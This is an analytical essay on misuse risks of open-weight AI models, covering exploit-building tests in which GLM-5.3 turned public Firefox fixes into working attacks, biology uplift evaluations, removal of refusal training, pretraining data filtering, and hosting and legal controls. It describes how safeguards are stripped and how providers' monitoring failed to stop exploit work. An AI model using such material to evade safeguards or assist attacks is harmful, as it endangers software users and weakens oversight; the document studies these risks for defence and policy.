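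A high score for finding flaws in publicly available code may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software. Irregular's researchers planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, probably because the original was in its training data. This gave it a clue or supported what it had already found. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so this doesn't necessarily explain why one model scores higher than another.

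### Attacking before the update arrives

When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, they publish the corrected code before users receive the new version. Security specialists call the time in between the patch gap. During the gap, an attacker can study the correction, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted model.

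*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The model was given only information available when each version came out. For all six, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without a further click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

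The attacks weren't quite as easy as that price suggests. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same amount on Google Chrome, where every attack failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October.

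The researchers used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interrupted the experiments. The providers could have watched for suspicious activity, but they either didn't notice it or didn't act. Publishing the weights makes it impossible to monitor every use of the model, but that doesn't explain this failure.

The experiment also shows a drawback of giving defenders early access to a strong model. They find more flaws and publish more fixes, and attackers can learn from each fix until users install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the main release. Both browsers already update every week, but that may still be too slow if an exploit takes less than two days. These measures would also help against closed models and human attackers. The researchers make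 no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### What has happened since

Lambert thought the results alarmed people too much. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that the model had reached the ability that made Mythos Preview seem dangerous in April, but that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He called the warnings a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and expected it to prove false.

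Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". The flaws included one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service that stores programmers' code. The Wall Street Journal reported that cyberattack responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions.

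On 30 October, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still expected existing problems to accelerate, not a collapse, but he was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster. He did not treat the Binance theft as strong evidence, because cryptocurrency companies have always been hacked.

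Neither the quiet September nor the busy October settles the dispute. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to notice. Disclosed flaws are those that somebody has reported, often so that they can be fixed, and disclosures rise when defenders search harder. The companies with the strongest closed models had been encouraging defenders to do so. Lambert doesn't trace the October flaws to GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model, and he suspects that much of the activity comes from people trying to repair the internet.

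The closest reported case to an attack with an open model is an August attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reports that the security company Dream found the attackers had used "open-source AI agents", but it doesn't name a model. "Agent" often means the software that connects a model to tools, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model. The better-documented break-ins involved closed models, but using a closed model also leaves records with a company.

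Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that harm could grow without one spectacular attack. Criminal hacking is an economy in which some people sell access to broken-into networks, others sell tools and others move money. He says that no single task holds back most of this economy, but that a private model could help with many. One person could direct several AI agents as they break into a network, stay inside it and spread to other machines. Anthropic has documented similar operations on its own service. If Saxe is right, the damage may appear as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which would be hard to attribute to a particular model. He is alarmed by this risk but doesn't oppose open release.

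Counting successful attacks over many months would test Lambert's prediction better than counting disclosed flaws. But investigators would still need the attacker's files to know which model was involved.

### Biology

Researchers can't safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon by letting them try, so they ask the model about difficult steps and compare its answers with those of experts or other models. The results are less direct evidence of real harm than a working exploit is.

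OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that someone with considerable skill and computing power would do more than remove the refusals. They therefore trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating a threat, and the model could browse the web. They compared both versions with other open and closed models.

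The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The altered model might have let people do slightly more in biology than existing open-weight models did, but it wasn't a substantial advance on the best of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is stronger than a test of refusals because it measures what a capable attacker might get from the weights. But it covers one model family from 2025, and OpenAI ran it on a model it wanted to release. The finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 also gives little reassurance about an open model released a year later. Thinking Machines' similar tests of Inkling provide evidence about that model, but not about stronger ones.

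More recent evidence about GLM-5.2 is worrying but limited. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI tested the model on offensive cybersecurity and on biology that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both areas.

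In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. SaferAI used different questions, so its result doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 never refuses questions about biology. CAISI also ran the American models with the filters from their public services, so part of the difference comes from those filters rather than from refusal training.

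The agency measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the detail was correct. A long, confident answer with a mistake in it could waste a would-be attacker's time. SaferAI's result suggests that GLM-5.2 has substantial knowledge, but neither test observed anyone using the model's help in a laboratory. The evidence therefore supports concern about the next few generations of open models more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much GLM-5.2 adds to the risk.

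### Ability, weak safeguards and removal

A dangerous result can have three causes. The model may be highly capable, its developer may have released it with weak safeguards, or someone may have removed its refusal training later. A simple product shows how they interact:

chance that a request succeeds = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt works

Suppose a capable model succeeds in 12% of the attacks it attempts, and a small one in 0.5%. The table uses invented refusal rates.

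| Model | Attempts the request | Attempt works | Request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, strong refusal training | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Capable, weak refusal training | 90% | 12% | 10.8% |
| Capable, refusal training removed | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Small, refusal training removed | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Removing refusal training makes success ten times as likely if the training was strong, but hardly changes it if the training was weak, because the model was already attempting nearly everything. A small model with no refusals is less dangerous here than a capable one that refuses 90% of the time.

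The cyber results mostly resemble the second row. CAISI didn't test any version with its refusal training removed, and Irregular used the official release of GLM-5.3. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks, it refused none, so removing its refusals couldn't have made it attempt more of them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the joint tests either. For this kind of work, the concern is that capable open-weight models were released with little to stop misuse, and modified versions add little to that risk.

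Removing the safeguards matters more when a request is openly harmful. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and some of the biology questions. CAISI says its figures are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running it themselves can remove those refusals. The high compliance of modified models in other tests supports this.

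The three causes need different responses. Stronger refusal training helps against people who won't alter a model or look for an altered copy. If people are likely to remove that training, a developer has to keep the weights private or limit what the model can do, for instance by filtering its training data. Taking down modified copies would have done almost nothing to prevent the Firefox attacks, because the researchers didn't need a modified copy.

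### Large models and small ones

The models that produced the alarming results are also much larger than most modified models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion weights, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says Z.ai built it on a base model with 700 billion. Either size is far too large for a laptop or a gaming PC. Most modified models fit on one, and none of the cyber tests described here measured a modified model that small.

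Small models may still help with harm that takes little technical skill, such as writing scam messages or abuse. Long attacks are limited by speed as well as ability. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on its simulated network. A home machine producing 50 tokens a second would need about 23 days to write that many, although much of the total is text the model reads, which is faster than writing.

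This protection may not last. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. If that also held for cyber ability, a home computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027. But the estimate was for general performance, and small models may take longer to catch up on long attacks than on ordinary questions.

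A model's size is also a weaker barrier for an organised group than for a curious individual. A criminal who can't fit GLM-5.3 on a laptop can rent servers. The computing for an attack on a widely used browser costs about $1,000, which could be far less than the attack brings in.

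## Whether protection can be built into the weights

Refusals and monitoring matter because capable models have learned things that could help someone do serious harm. If a model had never learned them, its developer could publish the weights without relying on refusals, and the novelist and the moderator could run a version that never refuses. People would then have much less reason to argue about who controls the model.

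Refusal training can't build lasting protection into the weights, because it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place and anyone who holds the weights can undo it. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about intervening earlier in training, because users can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned.

### How filtering works

Filtering means removing documents on dangerous subjects before the model trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on biology and described each step.

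The developer first has to choose which topics to filter out. The team used the topics covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. This let them study filtering without handling dangerous information.

The next step is to find the documents among the hundreds of millions in a training set, and examining each one closely would take too much computing. A language model listed telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the chosen topics, and a simple program searched the training data for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A word such as "pathogen" also appears in hospital leaflets, so a small classifier could then check the flagged documents and separate out the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the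 model.

The developer then removes the documents the search has found. The team's stronger filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there. Both discarded many harmless documents to miss fewer dangerous ones.

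Finally, the developer checks what the model has lost. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to reach that total, so any difference between the models should come from the content of the training data rather than the amount.

### What the filtered models knew

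The loss of knowledge was hard to measure because a model can answer some WMDP-Bio questions without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, so guessing at random should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also adapted 1,076 questions so that the options weren't shown together, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

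On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. On the second, they did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The protection held for 10,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once), more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had withstood. It also survived training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the best of the older methods. Without such resistance, people who adapt a model for innocent reasons could remove a safeguard by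 accident.

In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious and says 10,000 steps isn't very many in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. The team's own attempts took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors.

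Suitable text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. If text is the bigger obstacle, filtering would protect best against people who have a computer but know little biology. A group with its own specialists could assemble the text more easily, but would also need the model's help less. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

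The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing facts in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made them much worse at using the supplied text. But nothing the team tried withstood both retraining and supplied text.

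O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so in such cases the model may add little. But a model might explain a paper its user doesn't understand. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model that knows a subject may also search better than one that doesn't, because human experts search the web for specialist answers better than novices do. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

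### Newer and larger experiments

Anthropic researchers tested filtering on a wider range of weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over chance fell by a third. Scores on ordinary tests didn't fall significantly. The effect was weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, and the team didn't test whether retraining would reverse it.

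In the same experiment, a large model was the best of several classifiers at spotting harmful documents in a test set written by AI. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the AI-written documents were too unlike real ones.

A harmless article may contain a single dangerous sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents must either lose the article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could still read the unwanted tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker also replaced them. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried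 to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They measured the effect as

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology. They also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered model did, so filtering need not interfere with refusal training.

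Filtering worked better as the models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Even a small rise in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. Larger models also needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to restore medical ability, although this share fell faster for the older type of safeguard they compared with filtering.

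*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and larger models lost more ability. Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of it, though larger models needed more computation. Filtering therefore only delays recovery if the missing data are easy to obtain.

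These experiments don't show what would happen in the models that worry people most. Even by the lower estimate of its size, GLM-5.3 has more than 40 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which also weren't competitive with other open models of their size.

Developers have also filtered the training data for models they released, but there is less evidence that it worked. In the most informative case, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective. The way the filtering was done may explain this, but developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to tell. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for particular harms to future work. A developer that says it "filtered harmful content" may therefore not have filtered anything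 about weapons.

### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering training data suits biology because much of what a weapon-maker would need to know concerns particular findings, materials and laboratory conditions. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns many of these details from specific documents and can't work them out by reasoning alone. A developer can remove those documents and keep most of the other training data. The company still calls this an open question, because a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of the missing details.

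Hacking skill grows out of general programming ability. To find a flaw, a model has to follow what a program does and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended, and repairing the program takes the same skill. A filter could remove manuals on breaking into computers from the training data, but a model that programs well could still find flaws, and removing enough code to prevent that would ruin the model for ordinary work. The Firefox attacks also relied on published corrections supplied to GLM-5.3, so hiding older flaws from it in training would probably not have stopped them.

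Filtering training data is also a poor defence against abusive language. Almost any model that writes fluently can write an insult, even if its training data contained few. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model has to recognise abuse to reject it. However, filtering can affect some of a model's tendencies, as Tice and colleagues found when they removed discussion of AI.

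| What the developer wants to prevent | What the ability depends on | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Specialist facts in a small share of documents | Strong in small models, uncertain in large ones |
| Help with hacking | General programming ability | Unclear, and likely to harm ordinary programming |
| Abuse and willingness to help with harm | Ordinary language and the model's habits | Weak, and sometimes counterproductive |

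"Biology" may be too broad a label. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science or engineering than for some narrow topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Filtering therefore suits biology, where the case for keeping weights private is strongest. Many people who want a release threshold could accept a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, and most users would never notice it was missing. Filtering would do much less to settle the argument about cybersecurity.

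Filtering could still hinder a vaccine researcher who needs the same facts as a weapon-maker, and she would find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove a refusal. She could put the papers she needs in the prompt, since the main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied there. A hosted service could supply such material selectively. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge while keeping it out of the model itself. Hartford's complaint that somebody else decides what a model may do would also apply to the choice of which topics to filter.

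### Training a model to resist alteration

Another approach is to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover after the model has learned it. The aim is a model that stays safe when someone retrains it, or at least one that takes almost as much effort to alter as to train from scratch. Some methods simulate an attacker's changes during training and teach the model to withstand them. Others, often called unlearning, try to erase a subject from a finished model or scramble how the model processes it.

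Independent tests of these methods have been discouraging. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their methods resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best withstood only several hundred steps of harmful retraining. The more resistant methods also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

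The two sets of results differ partly because developers train against a few kinds of alteration, while an attacker can choose any kind. A method can also hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues conclude that this has happened with unlearning, and warn that some tests make safeguards look more durable than they are.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their filtered models false biology. This didn't clearly work better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

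Tse and colleagues describe recent work that separates an ability from the rest of the model during pretraining. The developer could then withhold that part and release the rest, so the public copy would not contain the ability for users to recover. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

Encryption could stop people from running or changing a model without authorisation, but current methods that keep a model encrypted while it runs can handle only tens of millions of weights. Encryption would also defeat much of the purpose of open weights, because users would need the developer's permission to run the model.

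### What researchers still lack

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. The most basic is that nobody can reliably predict which training documents produce which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong text or find that a dangerous skill has emerged from harmless material. Mistakes are also expensive, because they may appear only at the end of a long training run. Filters also have to work in many languages and on text, images and sound.

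Researchers also have no standard way to test altered versions of a model. Most have studied only retraining, but people can change a model in other ways, and a safeguard that survives retraining may fail against those.

After a model is released, researchers also need ways to tell which model a copy came from and how someone has changed it. Hidden marks in the weights can help, but ordinary changes such as quantisation can make some kinds of mark undetectable. Comparing weights can show that one model descends from another, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

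Casper and colleagues also checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, although some of these meant data used after pretraining. None mentioned training the model to resist alteration, and only OpenAI reported testing altered versions. The other developers may have done such work without publishing it, but Casper and colleagues also suggest that companies have little incentive to develop safeguards that cost money and that a determined user may eventually defeat.

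## Who can act once the weights are public

Nobody has yet shown how to build lasting protection into the weights of a highly capable model, so limiting misuse also depends on what people do after release. A model passes from its developer to a hosting site, then to a program that runs it on a home machine or a rented server, and it may be built into an application before it reaches a user. Someone at each step can refuse to pass the model on or add a check.

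### The developer and its licence

Only the developer can change what every copy contains. It can filter the training data, test altered versions, give defenders early access or decide not to publish. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 gave its partners some time but didn't stop others from removing the model's refusals. About six weeks after the release, Hugging Face was hosting a modified version that its publisher advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker also reports that GLM-5.3, with its safety restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests.

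After release, the developer can still rely on its licence to restrict use. The MIT licence, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, requires people to keep the copyright notice and restricts almost nothing else. Apache 2.0 adds terms about patents and trademarks but doesn't limit what anyone may use the model for. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable-use policy that prohibits uses including weapons development, malware and child abuse material. Responsible AI Licences, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* promotes, also restrict harmful uses and require anyone who shares the model to pass on the restrictions.

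Normally only the company that granted a licence can enforce it. A person who loses money to a scam written with the model isn't a party to the licence, so they can't sue under it. The company would have to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and perhaps sue in another country. It also isn't settled whether copyright protects weights. Licences therefore mostly affect businesses, which have lawyers and something to lose, and have very little effect on private users.

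A restrictive licence can help a developer get public copies taken down. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices from people who believe a file infringes their intellectual property. If the uploader contests the notice, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary. Z.ai gave up most of this power over GLM-5.3 by releasing it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and publish the result.

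### Hugging Face's choices

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models for over 18 million users. Its content policy prohibits material that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". The company can remove files and suspend accounts. According to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, it also reserves the right to moderate other content as machine learning advances.

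None of these rules clearly covers a model that merely lacks refusals. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, roughly 0.2% of its total. In early October, it took down the version of GLM-5.3 advertised for attacks. Other models from the same publisher stayed up, including a second modified GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. The publisher said this second version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another publisher's version, also advertised for offensive cybersecurity, stayed up although its makers said they had tested it writing working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and not the others.

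If the company's rule is to remove models advertised for attacks, it hasn't applied the rule consistently. Publishers could also easily avoid such a rule by deleting the word "offensive" from a model's description without changing the model.

Hugging Face deals with ordinary malware much faster. In November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Password-stealing code has no innocent purpose and harms the person who downloads it, whereas a modified model works as described, and an analyst may want it for the same reason as an intruder.

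People in the field disagree about what Hugging Face should do. Weidmann says most of the demand for modified models comes from legitimate research. Woodward wants a conversation with Hugging Face about hosting them, but accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Arditi would look for a compromise that lets people customise models without removing almost every safeguard.

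Removing a modified model also achieves less than it appears to, because other accounts repackage such models. One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies derived from them persist elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* similarly describes how users re-uploaded image models to Hugging Face from another site, Civitai.

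Removal could still reduce casual use, since many people will try only the first model they find. 10a Labs calls the repackaging accounts the narrowest point in the supply, and acting against a few of them would affect more copies than acting against the many people who make the originals. But these accounts mostly do routine conversions. One of the largest has converted more than 26,000 models, few of them uncensored. Banning it would inconvenience many users of ordinary models, and someone else could take over the work.

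Nvidia will probably soon own Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a deal to buy the site for $12.93 billion. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. The llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face in February, so the deal would give Nvidia both the main library of open models and the most widely used program for running them at home. Nvidia could afford much more careful review, but it profits when more people run models.

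### Programs, servers and applications

The makers of local inference software can choose which models appear in their catalogues, and this seems to strongly affect which models people use. 10a Labs found that the instructions for 43% of the applications in its study mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of modified models ran 30% of the applications, mainly because users could get it from Ollama's catalogue with a single command. Removing such models from the catalogue would make them less convenient to use, though anyone could still load the files by hand.

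These companies can also set safer defaults. Ollama, for example, could include a classifier that is on until the user turns it off. Someone would soon remove a compulsory check from an open-source program such as llama.cpp, because anyone can edit the code and publish a version without it.

Some companies that rent out computing power run a model themselves and sell its answers, so they can read requests, filter them and ban customers. They might not do so, however. In the Firefox experiments, no provider interrupted the researchers' work with GLM-5.3. Other companies rent out an empty server and normally know only who is paying and how much computing power the customer uses. They could find out which model is running only by inspecting the server, and an analyst working there with a client's private code would be right to object.

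Both kinds of company matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on a home machine. Checking customers' identities and responding quickly to complaints could make those models harder to misuse without affecting people who run small ones. But a criminal can use a stolen account, a provider in another country or one of the thousands of machines that owners have left open to the internet.

Application developers decide who else can use a modified model. They can check users' ages, filter output and keep records, but some have a commercial reason to offer fewer restrictions. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to both ordinary and uncensored models and paid a well-known publisher to make a modified model for it. Other accounts then uploaded 73 copies of that model to Hugging Face. An application's rules help only if someone keeps enforcing them, because users can reword banned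 prompts, as some did on the role-play site.

Code-sharing sites partly limit what builders can publish. GitHub bars content that directly supports active attacks, but only if it had no "implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" before the abuse. This allows tools that test a company's defences, and probably many that a criminal would find just as useful.

### What users can do for themselves

Only users know what a private model is for, and the honest ones mostly need to protect themselves. In late November, a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that hid a Windows trojan, a program that lets a stranger control the computer, or contained tampered chat templates. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two models labelled "uncensored" made up the largest group, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).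 Hugging Face disabled the files, but one copy remained on Ollama.

Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but that scan may have missed other kinds of attack. People looking for a modified model still face a particular risk because they often download from anonymous accounts. The novelist can reduce this risk by choosing a publisher with a long record and not running any extra code that comes with the weights. Users can also see malware scan results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

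### Laws on releasing a model

The European Union has the most detailed rules on release. Its AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, including as a download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep technical documents for the authorities, give documents to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

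Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and share the model, and the developer can't charge for it. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer that charges commercial users loses the exemption, and one that collects personal data in return for access may lose it too.

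The exemption also ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the EU presumes above a certain amount of training computation. A common estimate is

training computation ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × number of training tokens

For the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Training computation | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose |
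| More than 10²⁵ operations | The EU presumes systemic risk, and the open-source exemptions end |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | California's law on frontier models applies |

Olmo 3 falls between the first two thresholds. A model that uses 66 billion weights for each token, as MiniMax-M4 does, would pass the second after about 25 trillion training tokens. The Commission can also designate a less heavily trained model if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

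Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. But protection from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download the model, and a developer can't easily report incidents on machines it knows nothing about.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw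 a model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), but such an order wouldn't reach existing copies of open weights.

The United States has no federal law that stops a company from publishing weights, and the government's safety review is voluntary. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

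California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers above its computing threshold to report serious safety incidents. The act covers open release because it defines deployment to include giving someone a model to modify or copy, but it does not forbid it. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

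China regulates public AI services more strictly than the publication of weights. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Those companies are responsible for the content, and many have to register and pass a security assessment. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese company can therefore face much looser rules on the weights it releases worldwide than on the chatbot it runs in China.

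The best argument for regulating release is that it applies to a few large, identifiable companies before copies spread. But a country can bind only the companies that want to do business there, and its residents can still download models published elsewhere. Thresholds based on training compute are also a crude guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute. The EU can partly correct for this by designating individual models.

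### Laws on altering a model

In the EU, someone who alters a general-purpose model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the alteration used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

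Almost nobody who modifies a model will reach these limits. A third of Olmo 3's training computation, for example, is about 3.8 × 10²³ operations. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/200,000 of that amount. Someone who did exceed the limit would have to document only the modification and the new data, unless the resulting model posed systemic risk.

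The Commission set the computation limit high to protect people who adapt models for ordinary purposes, such as a hospital that tunes one on its own letters. That is a good reason, but the amount of computation used doesn't show how dangerous the resulting model is. Removing a capable model's refusals takes very little computation and can affect risk far more than extensive retraining on poetry. The Commission might argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk even below the limit. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

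A law could instead apply only to people who publish modified models. Private modification is a poor target for any law because the police could rarely discover it. The strongest argument for a law on publishing, which Woodward makes, is that publishing gives modified models to people who couldn't have made them. The strongest argument against such a law is that the analyst and the moderator often depend on the same publishers, while a criminal group can hire someone to modify a model.

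### Laws on tools and harmful acts

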